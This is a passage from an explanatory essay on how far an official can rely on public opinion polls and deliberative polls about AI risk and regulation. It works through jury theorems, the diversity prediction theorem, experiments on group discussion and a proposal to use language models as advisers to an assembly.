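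Voters also don't build on one another's work. Poll respondents answer separately, and counting their answers can't combine part of one person's idea with part of another's. Hong and Page's result therefore gives the official no reason to trust the majority in her poll. It gives her a better reason to involve the public earlier, when someone is writing the policy. She could ask a mixed group of nurses, engineers, small-business owners and lawyers to look for loopholes in a draft licence for frontier AI. They would share a goal for the task and could show one another the loopholes they found, and someone with an unusual job might notice one that every specialist had missed.

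Whom to invite depends on what kind of diversity the task needs. Hong and Page's result concerns functional diversity, meaning differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. They think age, sex or background plausibly influences this, but warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and more trouble communicating. The 2018 paper *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that people draw unjustified conclusions when they confuse different concepts of diversity. A sample that matches the population on census categories may still include nobody who knows how companies evade licences.

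### The diversity prediction theorem

Arguments for trusting crowds often cite a second result by Hong and Page, which concerns numerical estimates. If several people guess a quantity and we average their guesses, then

crowd error = average error − diversity.

The crowd error is the squared distance between the average guess and the true value. The average error is the mean of the individuals' squared errors, and the diversity is the mean squared distance between the guesses and their average. Suppose three people guess 10, 20 and 60 and the true value is 20. Their average guess is 30.

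| Guess | Squared error | Squared distance from the average guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 400 |
| 20 | 0 | 100 |
| 60 | 1,600 | 900 |
| Mean | 566.7 | 466.7 |

The crowd error is (30 − 20)² = 100, which is 566.7 − 466.7.

This works for any guesses at all. Write s for a guess, c for the average guess and t for the true value. Each person's error s − t is the sum of (s − c) and (c − t), so its square is

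(s − c)² + (c − t)² + 2(s − c)(c − t).

When we average over everyone, the first term becomes the diversity and the second is the crowd error. The third becomes zero because guesses above the average balance guesses below it. The average error is therefore the diversity plus the crowd error, and rearranging gives the theorem. The proof does not require people to be well informed, honest or independent.

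The identity holds for every crowd, so it can't be used to tell a good crowd from a bad one. Suppose the same three people make the same guesses but the true value is 130. The diversity is still 466.7, but the average error is 10,466.7 and the crowd error is 10,000. An official who doesn't yet know the true value can calculate the diversity of the guesses, but not the average error or the crowd error. If she polled the public on how many people AI will kill by 2040, widely scattered answers would not show that their average was close to the true number.

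The official also can't improve a crowd merely by adding variety. If the third person had guessed 90 instead of 60 when the true value was 20, diversity would have risen from 466.7 to 1,266.7, but the average error would have risen to 1,666.7 and the crowd error from 100 to 400. Landemore has written that an extra unit of diversity reduces collective error as much as an extra unit of ability does. Romaniega objects that the two can't vary independently, because both depend on the same guesses. Landemore's claim is correct only if the average error stays the same. For example, two people who both guess 30 when the true value is 20 have a crowd error of 100. If one guesses 10 instead, each is still off by 10, but the errors cancel and the crowd is right. Variety helps when people err in opposite directions, and the official cannot tell from the guesses alone whether they do.

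The theorem also guarantees that the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average member's. This is a weak guarantee because the crowd may still do worse than its best member. In the first example, one person guessed 20 and was exactly right.

### Experiments on groups

Reijula and Kuorikoski point out that the main support for the claim that diversity beats ability comes from mathematical and computer models rather than controlled experiments. Experiments have tested parts of the claim, and their results depend heavily on the task.

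*Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) used simulations and experiments to compare two ways for a group to solve a problem. In one, people worked one after another, each building on the last person's solution, much as in Hong and Page's model. In the other, everyone worked alone and the group took the best solution. Which method did better depended on the members' skill and the complexity of the problem. Both methods require someone who can tell which solution is best.

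Psychologists call a problem highly demonstrable if a person who has the right answer can easily prove it to others. A sum is highly demonstrable, but many problems, such as choosing a business strategy, are not. *The more the merrier?*, a 2018 study of groups whose members do not interact, found that larger groups may perform worse on complex problems with low demonstrability. Question A has very low demonstrability, because a person with the correct forecast can't prove it before the deadline. It is much easier to demonstrate whether a draft licence lets a company avoid the rules by splitting one model into two.

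Crowds do best at estimation. When researchers formed random groups from more than 2,000 people who had each guessed a quantity, the average guess of groups with more than 40 members beat the best quarter of individual guesses. The fantasy-soccer study in the fifth step, in which diverse crowds beat crowds of top performers, also involved a task with frequent, measurable results. These findings favour asking the public for numbers, such as how much electricity bills will rise, rather than for a verdict. They give much less support to a majority's judgment about an unprecedented catastrophe. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews earlier research in which it is often unclear whether diversity or ability matters more for group decisions and creative problem-solving. Writing a policy on AI involves both kinds of task.

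## Seventh step: see what information and discussion do to the verdict

Nobody can directly observe how competent lay voters are on AI risk, but an official can see how their answers change as they learn more. Suppose 65% of the public expects a licence for frontier AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If 70% of the people who have studied the question agree, the majority doesn't depend on ignorance. If only 40% do, the poll result mostly reflected a lack of information. Some researchers estimate statistically what a population would think if everyone were well informed, while others inform a sample of people and then ask them again.

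### Estimating what an informed public would think

Larry Bartels (1996) estimated how Americans would have voted in six presidential elections if they had been well informed. He compared people who were alike in characteristics such as age, income and education but differed in political knowledge, and used the difference in their votes to estimate the effect of knowledge for people of that kind. He then replaced every vote with the one predicted for a well-informed person of the same kind. He found that sitting presidents had done nearly five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate. Scott Althaus (2003) applied similar methods to opinions on policy.

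The official can't get the same result by looking only at well-informed respondents, because these respondents differ from the public in other ways. In this invented poll on slowing frontier AI, each of the two age groups makes up half the public.

| Age group | Share well informed | Support among the well informed | Support among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 50 and over | 20% | 66% | 80% |

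About 63% of the public supports the slowdown, compared with 47% of well-informed respondents, three quarters of whom are under 50. If everyone became well informed and each age group stayed the same size, support would be 53%. Knowledge lowers support by ten points in this example, but a majority still supports the slowdown.

The estimate depends on comparing people who are alike except in what they know. A software engineer may know more about AI than her neighbour of the same age and education, but she may also stand to lose income from a slowdown. The method would then count an effect of her salary as an effect of her knowledge. Martin Gilens (2001) avoided this problem by telling a randomly chosen group of survey respondents that foreign aid was less than 1% of the federal budget. Fewer of them wanted to cut foreign aid than of the respondents he hadn't told. An experiment like this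 measures how one fact changes opinion, but someone has to decide which fact matters.

### Measuring opinion before and after discussion

A deliberative poll gives people many facts and arguments at once. James Fishkin of Stanford University began developing the method in the late 1980s. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* counts more than 150 such polls in 50 countries. Organisers survey a random sample, send participants a briefing, divide them into moderated small groups, let them question competing experts and then survey them again. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, the aim is to show what the whole public would think under good conditions.

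Participants also have more reason to pay attention than voters do, because a ballot in a national vote almost never decides the result, while a person in a group of ten can affect what the others think. Fishkin says in a report by democracy.community that this is why the method overcomes "rational ignorance".

*Can deliberation save democracy?*, a newspaper column (Bzdek, 2026), describes how much discussion can change opinion. In September 2019, 523 Americans met in Dallas to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Support among the Republicans for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many of them had worried that these immigrants pay no taxes or commit a lot of crime, and the briefing and discussions contradicted both beliefs. Support among the Democrats for a government-funded bond for every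 newborn child fell from 62% to 21% once they considered the cost. The two groups moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most.

Both of those majorities disappeared within one event. A poll on slowing AI that mentions the danger of AI but not the downsides of slowing it could produce a majority as fragile as the one for the child bond.

Opinion can also change because of news, or because answering a survey makes people think about the subject. Organisers therefore survey a control group twice, with no discussion in between. If support among participants falls from 60% to 50% while support in the control group falls from 60% to 57%, the estimated effect of deliberation is a fall of seven points.

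A citizens' jury is smaller and usually lasts longer. A dozen or two people hear evidence for several days and then write joint recommendations. Because they reach their verdict together, the official should count it as one piece of evidence, however many people signed it.

### Competence and independence

Discussion can make voters more competent, but it also exposes them to the same arguments and so adds a common cause of error. Under Condorcet's original theorem, these effects oppose each other, and nobody can say in general which is stronger. Dietrich and Spiekermann treat discussion like any other common cause and hold it fixed. The official then only has to ask whether the discussion makes voters more likely to be right on the question they face.

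They also quote the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who distinguishes copying another voter's answer from being persuaded by that voter's argument. A copied vote adds nothing, but a voter who is persuaded has judged the argument for herself. Even so, a wrong argument can persuade a whole group.

In the third step's example, each voter was right 60% of the time on the 70% of questions where the shared evidence helped, and 40% of the time on the rest. Suppose discussion only makes people more familiar with that same evidence, so that the 60% and 40% become 75% and 25%. Alternatively, suppose discussion brings out facts that few people knew, so that the shared evidence becomes helpful on a third of the questions where it had been misleading.

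| | One voter is right | Majority of a very large electorate is right |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 54% | 70% |
| Discussion repeats the shared evidence | 60% | 70% |
| Discussion brings out new evidence | 56% | 80% |

Repetition improves individual voters more than new evidence does, but only new evidence improves the majority. So participants may score higher on a quiz after the event without giving the official a more reliable verdict.

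### Sharing what each person knows

*Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) models how evidence spreads in a discussion. Each person starts with some of the available sources, which may be facts, arguments or personal experiences. Each source supports one of two answers with a certain strength. People add up the strengths of the sources they hold and favour the answer with the larger total. In a discussion, each person shares some of their sources and absorbs some of those that others share.

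A majority vote without discussion can waste evidence in three ways:

- It overcounts widespread evidence, because a fact that a thousand people know affects a thousand votes.
- It ignores differences in how much people know, because a voter with strong evidence has the same single vote as everyone else.
- It misses conclusions that require two pieces of evidence, if no one person holds both.

Suppose nine people vote on whether a regulator will take more than a year to decide AI licence applications. All nine have read that a similar agency was slow, which supports yes with strength 1. One used to work for the regulator and knows that it has just doubled its staff, which supports no with strength 2. Without discussion, yes wins by 8 to 1, although the evidence as a whole favours no. If she explains what she knows and five of the others take it into account, no wins by 6 to 3.

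Dietrich and Spiekermann prove two jury theorems with this model. Even a very large group can't do better than an ideal reader who has every source, like the one in the first step. Suppose each source alone points to the correct answer 69% of the time. A reader with five such sources is right 87% of the time, and one with twenty is right 99%. If each source alone is right only 58% of the time, a reader with five is right 67%.

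The theorems also give conditions under which a large group reaches this limit. Without discussion, the group reaches it if every voter has more than an 87% chance of holding each of five sources. At 87%, about half the voters hold all five (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). Hardly any public could meet this condition on AI. With discussion, a voter can start with only a 20% chance of holding each source if she absorbs 85% of the sources that others share. Her chance of holding each source then rises to 88% (1 − 0.8 × 0.15).

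Discussion helps a group make better use of evidence that somebody in it already has. To get evidence that nobody in the group has, the official needs more participants, better experts or new research. Adding citizens to a discussion of question C, the data-centre ban, may bring in facts about wells and noise. For question A, the forecast of a catastrophe, most extra participants would bring only evidence that the others had already read.

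### When discussion spreads an error

Suppose instead that each of the nine people knows one fact about the regulator that the others don't. Six of these facts support no and three support yes, so the group first votes no by 6 to 3, which matches the evidence. One of the facts for yes is a vivid story about an application that took three years, and it is slightly stronger than each of the other facts, which are technical and hard to explain. In the discussion, the story is the only fact the others learn. It slightly outweighs the one fact held by each of the six people who favoured no, so all nine now vote yes, although the evidence as a whole still supports no.

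Dietrich and Spiekermann identify four situations in which discussion makes majorities less accurate:

- People start with separate evidence that does not overlap.
- People share badly but absorb very well, so the few sources that anyone mentions reach everybody.
- Some sources are much easier to share than others.
- Some sources are much easier to absorb than others.

In all four cases, the harm comes from overcounting whatever spreads most widely, but these cases are exceptions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2022) presented simulations of nine voters and five sources alongside an earlier version of the paper. In these simulations, discussion always made the majority more accurate when everyone shared a good deal and the process treated all people and sources alike.

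They recommend that people share a substantial amount of evidence and that no kind of evidence has an advantage, but some people may have more influence than others. The online platform that democracy.community describes uses an AI moderator, which limits speakers to 45 seconds at a time and encourages quiet participants to talk. The encouragement should help because it brings out evidence that others lack. The time limit may hurt because someone can tell the story of a frightening chatbot in 45 seconds, but may not be able to explain why a safety test is unreliable.

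### Deliberative polls on AI

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed proposals in Colorado's law on AI systems that make predictions or decisions about people at work, in health care and in housing. The results therefore apply to rules for today's software, not to catastrophe or a slowdown of frontier AI.

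Samples of this size can detect only fairly large changes. Suppose 30% of participants and 20% of the control group change their answer to a yes-or-no question between the surveys. The margin of error on the effect of deliberation is then about 9 points for the national sample and about 18 for Colorado. The shifts of 39 and 41 points in Dallas would stand out in either sample, but a six-point shift could easily be due to chance.

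A month later the lab surveyed and briefed 503 people from the United States and India on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agents came with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before a final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives the same account and adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent. Both summaries give participants' final views but not how many people changed their minds, so the official needs to get that figure from the full results.

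Earlier forums on chatbots had similar results. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* reports a recurring theme in them, that people accept many uses of chatbots as long as they are properly informed. The available evidence therefore suggests that discussion leads people to attach conditions to AI rather than reject it. But the forums asked about particular products and uses, and somebody who accepts an agent that books flights may still want the government to slow the development of far more capable systems.

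Conversations with chatbots might one day replace some of these events at much lower cost. The Cosmos Institute's article proposes that an AI system's influence on a user's views should resemble that of a deliberative poll on the same topic. To test models against this standard, researchers had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading AI models. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls on those proposals. This is reassuring about the models as a group, but it doesn't show that either method moves people towards the truth. It also gives little assurance about questions such as B, where the models' developers have a stake in the answer.

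### People who use AI and people who don't

Surveys that compare users with non-users are a cheaper but weaker test. A 2026 survey by Johns Hopkins University found that people who use AI daily also wanted regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers from 1,320 American adults in June and July, grouped by how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it between once and "a few times", and heavy users many times or almost every day.

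| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| About the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI's impact on the US will be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users are much less pessimistic than non-users, but most of them still want more regulation. If the whole public answered as heavy users do, the share saying "too little" would fall from 68% to 63%. The eight-point gap between non-users and heavy users on regulation might be sampling error, but the 25-point gap in pessimism is too large for sampling error to explain.

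An earlier wave of the same survey found a similar pattern among optimists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 43% of those who expected AI's impact to be very positive still said the government had done too little, and 53% said it had done about the right amount. Among those who expected a very negative impact, 83% said too little. Only 7% of the 1,330 respondents, about 90 people, were in the most optimistic group, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower than 43%.

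These results count against the theory that the public wants regulation only because it has never used the technology or expects the worst from it. They are much weaker evidence about competence, for three reasons. First, people who dislike AI tend to avoid it, so dislike may explain both non-users' pessimism and their non-use. Second, someone who uses a chatbot every day for emails may know nothing about engineered viruses or how companies test their models. Third, the groups are unstable. The share of adults who said they used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16% in four months, although most respondents took part in both surveys.

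A question about regulation is also partly about values, so a heavy user may expect great benefits and still want strict rules.

### Who writes the briefing and who turns up

The organisers of a deliberative poll decide which facts participants hear first and how those facts are worded. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), which briefs respondents before asking their opinions, described some concerns about AI as "long term or hypothetical", giving the examples of bad actors using AI to take down energy grids or take control of military weapons systems. The 2024 version introduced the concerns after telling respondents that experts expected AI to add several trillion dollars to the global economy. Each statement may be fair, but "hypothetical" encourages people to discount a danger. A briefing that opened with the dangers and called the economic gains hypothetical could move opinion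 the other way.

Organisers also decide what the discussion is about. The forum on AI agents involved Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, and asked participants how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing for balance, and some of them also served as expert panellists. This review protected participants from one-sided information, but they had little opportunity to consider whether companies should build agents more slowly.

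The official can test how much the briefing matters by commissioning two, one from an organisation that favours a slowdown and one from an organisation that opposes it, and assigning participants to them at random. If both sets of participants move towards yes, the wording probably isn't the reason. If each set moves towards its own briefing's side, she has measured how persuasive the briefings are. She should also compare the small discussion groups. If nearly all move the same way, the movement doesn't depend on one forceful speaker, though it may still depend on the shared briefing.

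Organisers invite people at random, but only some accept. Suppose 40% of the public is worried about AI, and worried people are twice as likely to accept an invitation. Then 57% of the participants will be worried before they read anything. The official can detect this by comparing the participants' first survey with an ordinary poll, and organisers can correct it by weighting. She can't as easily tell whether people who volunteer for a weekend of discussion are unusually willing to change their minds.

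### Testing whether discussion moves people towards the truth

Informed people can agree and still be wrong, so the official needs to know how discussion affects accuracy on questions with known answers. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment in which 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires estimated eight general-knowledge quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions for a minute each. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, who published the results in 2018, found that averaging the agreed answers of as few as four groups was more accurate than averaging the whole crowd's first guesses.

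The groups never talked to one another, so a mistake in one didn't spread to the rest. This favours many small discussions over a single large one. But an argument about a tower's height is far easier to check than one about AI catastrophe.

The official could therefore add yes-or-no questions about AI to both surveys, choosing ones whose answers are known but that participants are unlikely to have heard about and the briefing doesn't cover. Suppose opinion moves towards the correct answer on 14 of 20 such questions. If the same 70% rate applied to her own question, a movement towards yes would multiply her odds on yes by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. With only 20 questions, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50%, which would leave her odds unchanged, to 85%, which would multiply them by nearly 6.

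This test is most useful for the forecasts within question B, such as how long regulators will take to decide applications. It is much less useful for question A because no settled question closely resembles it.

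## Eighth step: divide the decision between citizens and experts

The official has so far found few reasons to trust a lay majority's forecasts about AI. Defenders of democracy can reply that nobody needs those forecasts, because citizens can decide what they want and how much risk they will accept while experts supply the facts. A voter's ignorance of AI would then do little harm.

The American philosopher John Dewey made a similar argument in the 1920s. He said the wearer of a shoe knows best where it hurts, even if the shoemaker knows better how to mend it. He thought experts should discover and publish facts, and the public needed only the ability to judge how those facts bear on its common concerns. But he warned that experts who lose touch with the public stop knowing what it needs.

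### Christiano's division of labour

The philosopher Thomas Christiano develops this idea in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), a chapter of *Deliberative Systems*. In his account, citizens choose society's "basic aims", meaning the things people value for their own sake and the trade-offs between them. The aims can include limits on what the state may do. Citizens vote for parties that offer different packages of aims, legislators bargain over the packages, and experts and officials work out how to achieve the aims. Christiano says citizens are "in the driver's seat" if everyone else faithfully pursues the chosen aims.

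Christiano thinks most citizens can judge what an economy is for, but not whether free trade or protectionism works better. The 2017 Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post *values only voting* points out that having citizens vote only on values limits what they vote on, but not what government may do.

He gives three reasons for dividing the work this way. People come to understand their values and interests by living their lives, but most don't have time, alongside their jobs, to learn enough economics to assess a tariff. Whoever chooses the aims also controls most of what matters. Theories reflect the interests of particular groups less than aims do, so each person has a stronger claim to an equal say over the aims.

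In Christiano's account, citizens still influence factual inquiry. Through parties and interest groups, they can decide what experts study, suggest explanations and point out where a theory contradicts their experience. On question C, the data-centre ban, residents kept awake by noise might show that an acoustic model is wrong.

### Question B, divided

For question B, whether to slow frontier AI, citizens would choose the probability of catastrophe above which development should slow, and experts would estimate how probable catastrophe actually is. Suppose 1,000 citizens each name a threshold, as Ana and Ben did in the first step.

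| Threshold | Citizens who name it | Citizens with this threshold or a lower one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 200 |
| 1% | 250 | 450 |
| 5% | 300 | 750 |
| 10% | 250 | 1,000 |

The median threshold is 5%, so a majority wants a slowdown if the risk is above 5% and not otherwise. Development continues if experts estimate the risk at 3% and slows if they estimate it at 6%. A vote on thresholds gives the official an instruction for any estimate, while a yes-or-no vote on the slowdown would mix citizens' thresholds with their guesses about the risk.

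The thresholds still depend on forecasts of how much of the risk a slowdown would remove (see the first step). The official should therefore ask citizens only how many times as bad as the slowdown a catastrophe would be, and leave the rest of the calculation to experts. She also has to tell citizens what people would probably lose from the slowdown, so that they can make this comparison.

### Voting on the policy or on the claims behind it

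The official might prefer to let citizens judge some of the facts as well. She then has to decide whether they should vote on a policy as a whole or on each claim it depends on. The two methods can give opposite results, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges.

List, in *Collective Wisdom*, takes an example from the political scientist Jon Elster. In 1789 the French Constituent Assembly, which had three camps of roughly equal size, debated whether to have two legislative chambers.

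| Camp | Should we stabilise the regime? | Would two chambers stabilise it? | Should we have two chambers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactionaries | No | Yes | No |
| Moderates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radicals | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each camp was consistent, but the majority's answers to the three questions contradicted one another. The Assembly voted only on the last question and rejected two chambers. Elster thinks separate votes on the aim and the factual claim might have produced the opposite result, if members had voted honestly.

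When the claims behind a policy have correct answers, jury theorems can compare a vote on the policy with separate votes on the claims. Suppose a licence for frontier AI is the right policy only if it would make a catastrophe less likely and would cost the average household less than 1% of its income. Suppose also that both claims are true, and that each voter judges each claim correctly with probability 0.6, independently of the other claim and of other voters. A voter endorses the licence only if she accepts both claims, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. A large electorate voting on the licence would therefore almost certainly reject it, although the same electorate voting on each claim separately would almost certainly get both right.

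*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) proves that this happens whenever both claims are true and voters' competence on each is between 0.5 and about 0.71. The upper limit is the square root of one half, because a voter must be right on both claims more than half the time for a vote on the policy to be reliable. The competence needed on each claim rises to about 0.79 when the policy depends on three true claims, and to about 0.87 when it depends on five.

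The order reverses when a claim is false. A voter then reaches the correct verdict, rejecting the licence, if she rejects either claim, even if the one she rejects is true. The table gives the probability of a correct verdict on the licence when p = 0.6.

| Claims that are true | One voter | 11 voters, voting on the licence | 11 voters, voting on each claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 36% | 17% | 57% |
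| One | 76% | 97% | 81% |
| Neither | 84% | above 99% | 94% |

A group of 11 does better by voting directly on the licence than on each claim separately if the licence probably rests on a false claim. If the two claims are independent and equally likely to be true, both methods work equally well when each claim has about a 48% chance of being true. With thousands of voters, both methods almost always reject a bad licence, but only separate votes on the claims approve a good one.

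Bovens and Rabinowicz find the same general pattern in *Democracy and Argument*, using the example of a university deciding whether to give a teacher tenure. Voting on the whole question does better when voters are few, their competence is low and the claims are unlikely to be true. They also show that voting on each claim is always at least as good at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. The reasons matter to the official, because if the public rejects a licence, she needs to know whether to make it cheaper or more effective.

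These results assume that a voter's errors on the two claims are unrelated. List notes that if everyone who is right about one claim is also right about the other, the two methods always agree. At p = 0.6, a large public would approve a good licence in a single vote only if the correlation between a voter's two answers exceeded about 0.58. Errors about AI could be linked this strongly, since someone who distrusts AI companies may accept any claim in favour of regulating them.

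Separate votes also allow strategic voting, as Bovens and Rabinowicz point out. A person who opposes the licence for other reasons can vote against a claim that she believes. The result can also depend on how the question is divided, because a group may reject a policy when it votes on the most basic claims and accept it when it votes on broader ones. The official should publish her list of claims before the vote and let critics propose additions.

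Christiano's division resembles separate votes, except that citizens vote on the aim and experts judge the factual claim. It can therefore impose a policy that most citizens oppose. If experts in 1789 had agreed that two chambers would stabilise the regime, the division would have given France two chambers against the wishes of two thirds of the Assembly. An official can defend such a result if the opponents had the facts wrong, but the reactionaries agreed with the experts about the facts and opposed the policy because they rejected the aim.

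### Values in expert judgment

The division assumes that experts can report facts without bringing in their own values. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they can't, because a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices scientists make earlier in their work, such as how to classify an ambiguous result.

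Suppose a safety test flags 90% of dangerous AI models and 20% of safe ones, and one model in ten is dangerous. A flagged model then has a one in three chance of being dangerous. One expert thinks that releasing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as holding back a safe one, so she calls a model dangerous if the chance exceeds one in 11. Her colleague thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so he calls it dangerous only if the chance exceeds one half. They give opposite verdicts on a flagged model to the official, although they agree about the evidence.

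She can avoid this problem by asking both for a probability. Each will answer one in three, and the decision can then depend on how bad citizens think each mistake would be. Douglas's point still applies, because somebody had to decide which models counted as dangerous when the test was calibrated. *Machine Advisors* (Špecián 2024) discusses the work of the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who argues that expert bodies should publish dissenting opinions with their recommendations. Laypeople could then see where experts relied on assumptions or weighed one value against another.

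Defining "catastrophe" also requires a value judgment. Suppose citizens set a threshold of 1%, and experts give a 3% chance to an event that kills a million people and a 0.2% chance to one that kills a billion. Development slows if "catastrophe" means a million deaths and continues if it means a billion, so whoever writes the definition chooses the policy. Citizens should have the final say on the definition because it concerns what they most want to avoid, but they will need experts to draft precise alternatives. They could also set a threshold for each definition. Someone who thinks a billion deaths are a thousand times as bad as a million should set a threshold a thousand times lower for the larger event, and development would slow if the estimate for either event passed its threshold.

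### When experts disagree by orders of magnitude

Experts' estimates of the risk are far apart, as the fifth step showed. Suppose three experts put it at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and citizens have set a threshold of 2%. Christiano treats the expert community as a filter that rules out theories hardly any expert accepts. Policymakers may act on any theory with substantial support, even if they can't say why it is better than its rivals. This is reasonable when the remaining theories recommend similar policies. Here, though, a government could choose whichever expert suited it, so the citizens' threshold would not constrain its decision.

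The official can reduce this freedom by deciding how to combine the estimates before she sees them. If she thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right figure, her own probability should be their average, 3.7%, and development slows. If she uses the median, 1%, it continues. Citizens could choose the rule, because how cautious to be when experts disagree is partly a question of aims. They might decide that development should slow if a third of experts put the risk above the threshold. The choice of rule matters only if the threshold lies within the range of estimates. With a threshold of 20%, none of these three experts would support a slowdown.

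### Checking that experts serve the public's aims

Citizens who can't judge the facts also can't easily tell whether experts and officials have pursued the aims they chose. Christiano calls this a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of supervising someone who acts for you and knows more than you do. He describes four mechanisms that can help:

- **Solidarity:** people tend to pursue the aims of those who share their background or political views. A nurses' union can hire an AI adviser who cares about the same things as its members.
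- **Overlapping understanding:** an AI researcher can explain a result to a policy analyst, who explains it to a legislator or journalist, who explains it to voters. Each step loses detail, but people along the chain can notice mistakes.
- **Competition:** rival parties have experts of their own, who gain by exposing the other side's errors.
- **Sanctions:** an expert who defends a bad policy can lose her reputation, and a party that ignores its supporters' aims can lose their votes.

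He offers these as ways the division can work, not as a description of how governments usually behave, and admits that the evidence is incomplete. He says that experts' approval is a reliable guide only if the mechanisms are present to a significant degree, and that expertise paid for by one group is likely to reflect its interests. Competition is weaker on frontier AI than on tariffs, because so many of the best-informed experts work for AI companies. Voters can't punish a party for a poor estimate of a catastrophe in 2039 until it is too late, but they can punish it for rising electricity bills, so the sanctions work best on the least serious questions. The official could partly make up for this by requiring experts to publish short-term forecasts along with their estimate of the risk, and scoring the forecasts each year.

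### Aims that rest on mistakes

A citizen may say that his aim is to keep AI out of hospitals. If he wants this only because he thinks AI misdiagnoses more patients than doctors do, the ban is a means to his basic aim of good treatment, and he should drop it if he learns that AI misdiagnoses fewer. The official can find such cases by asking people whether they would still want something if the forecast behind it turned out to be wrong. If they wouldn't, she should ask what they wanted it for, and repeat the question until the answer no longer depends on a forecast.

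This is harder for a trade-off. A citizen who thinks a catastrophe is only ten times as bad as a slowdown may be counting on AI to cure cancer within five years. The briefing and discussion described in the seventh step can correct some of these beliefs before citizens set their thresholds. Experts' estimates may also change people's aims, since few people know how much safety they want until they learn what they would have to give up for it. So citizens should be able to revise their thresholds after seeing the estimates, although they may be tempted to pick whichever threshold leads to the policy they already preferred.

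Dewey wanted governments to treat every policy as a working hypothesis and revise it as its consequences appeared. This suits a slowdown, which a government can end if the costs are too high. It doesn't suit a decision to go ahead if the risk is real, because the government would revise the policy only after the catastrophe.

### AI systems as advisers

Špecián proposes replacing the human experts with large language models. He imagines an assembly of several hundred elected representatives that consults experts, deliberates and then votes by majority. The models would advise the representatives in place of the experts, but only humans would deliberate and vote.

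He argues that models are easier to consult than experts. They answer at once, without a scheduled hearing, and each representative can consult them separately. She can ask for a plainer explanation, steer the conversation towards the decision she faces and get an answer that combines economics, law and computer science. The models also have no careers to protect. Separate consultation might make the votes more independent, because representatives would no longer all rely on the same report.

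Špecián worries more about what he calls value imposition than about invented facts, which debate may expose. A model's developers influence what it emphasises and what it refuses to discuss, so their values could enter the assembly's decisions without a vote. He suggests democratically approved rules for the models, training for representatives, and several different models that criticise one another's output and generate dissenting views.

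His argument that errors cancel out depends on those different models. Suppose 301 representatives can only guess at a technical question. Each consults a model that is right 80% of the time, then adopts its answer half the time and guesses the other half. If they all consult the same model, the majority is right about 80% of the time, because it repeats nearly every mistake the model makes. If each third consults a different model, and the three models err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Real models probably gain less, since developers train them on much of the same text.

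The proposal is a conceptual argument, and Špecián calls for experiments that compare models with human advisers. An assembly would still need to separate aims from facts, because a model that recommends a policy has already weighed one aim against another. The assembly could instead ask the model what each of several thresholds would imply, and leave the choice to the representatives. The developers' stake in AI policy is another reason to do this.

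### What remains of the jury theorem

If aims have no correct answer, no majority for a 5% threshold, however large, is evidence that 5% is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems concern only whether decisions are correct, not people's rights to participate. Christiano instead bases citizens' authority over aims on equality. The choice affects everyone's interests, and people's views of the right aims tend to reflect their own backgrounds, so a fair procedure gives each person an equal say. On this view, high turnout is better because it leaves fewer people out, though it doesn't make the majority more likely to be right.

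The theorem still applies to the experts' verdicts on factual claims, subject to the doubts about shared errors from the fifth step. It also applies to claims that citizens can check for themselves, such as how loud a data centre is, and to whether people recognise their own interests. Christiano's claim that people understand their values through everyday life is a claim about competence. It is plausible for the noise, jobs and bills in question C, but less so for question B, because everyday life doesn't involve weighing a small chance of a million deaths against slower growth. Even if one threshold is correct, as a moral realist would say, the official has no settled cases to show how often people find it.

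## A worked case: what the polls favouring AI caution show

In nearly every 2026 poll that asked Americans about the speed and dangers of AI, the larger share favoured caution. The official can therefore run her checks on real results.

### The questions and the answers

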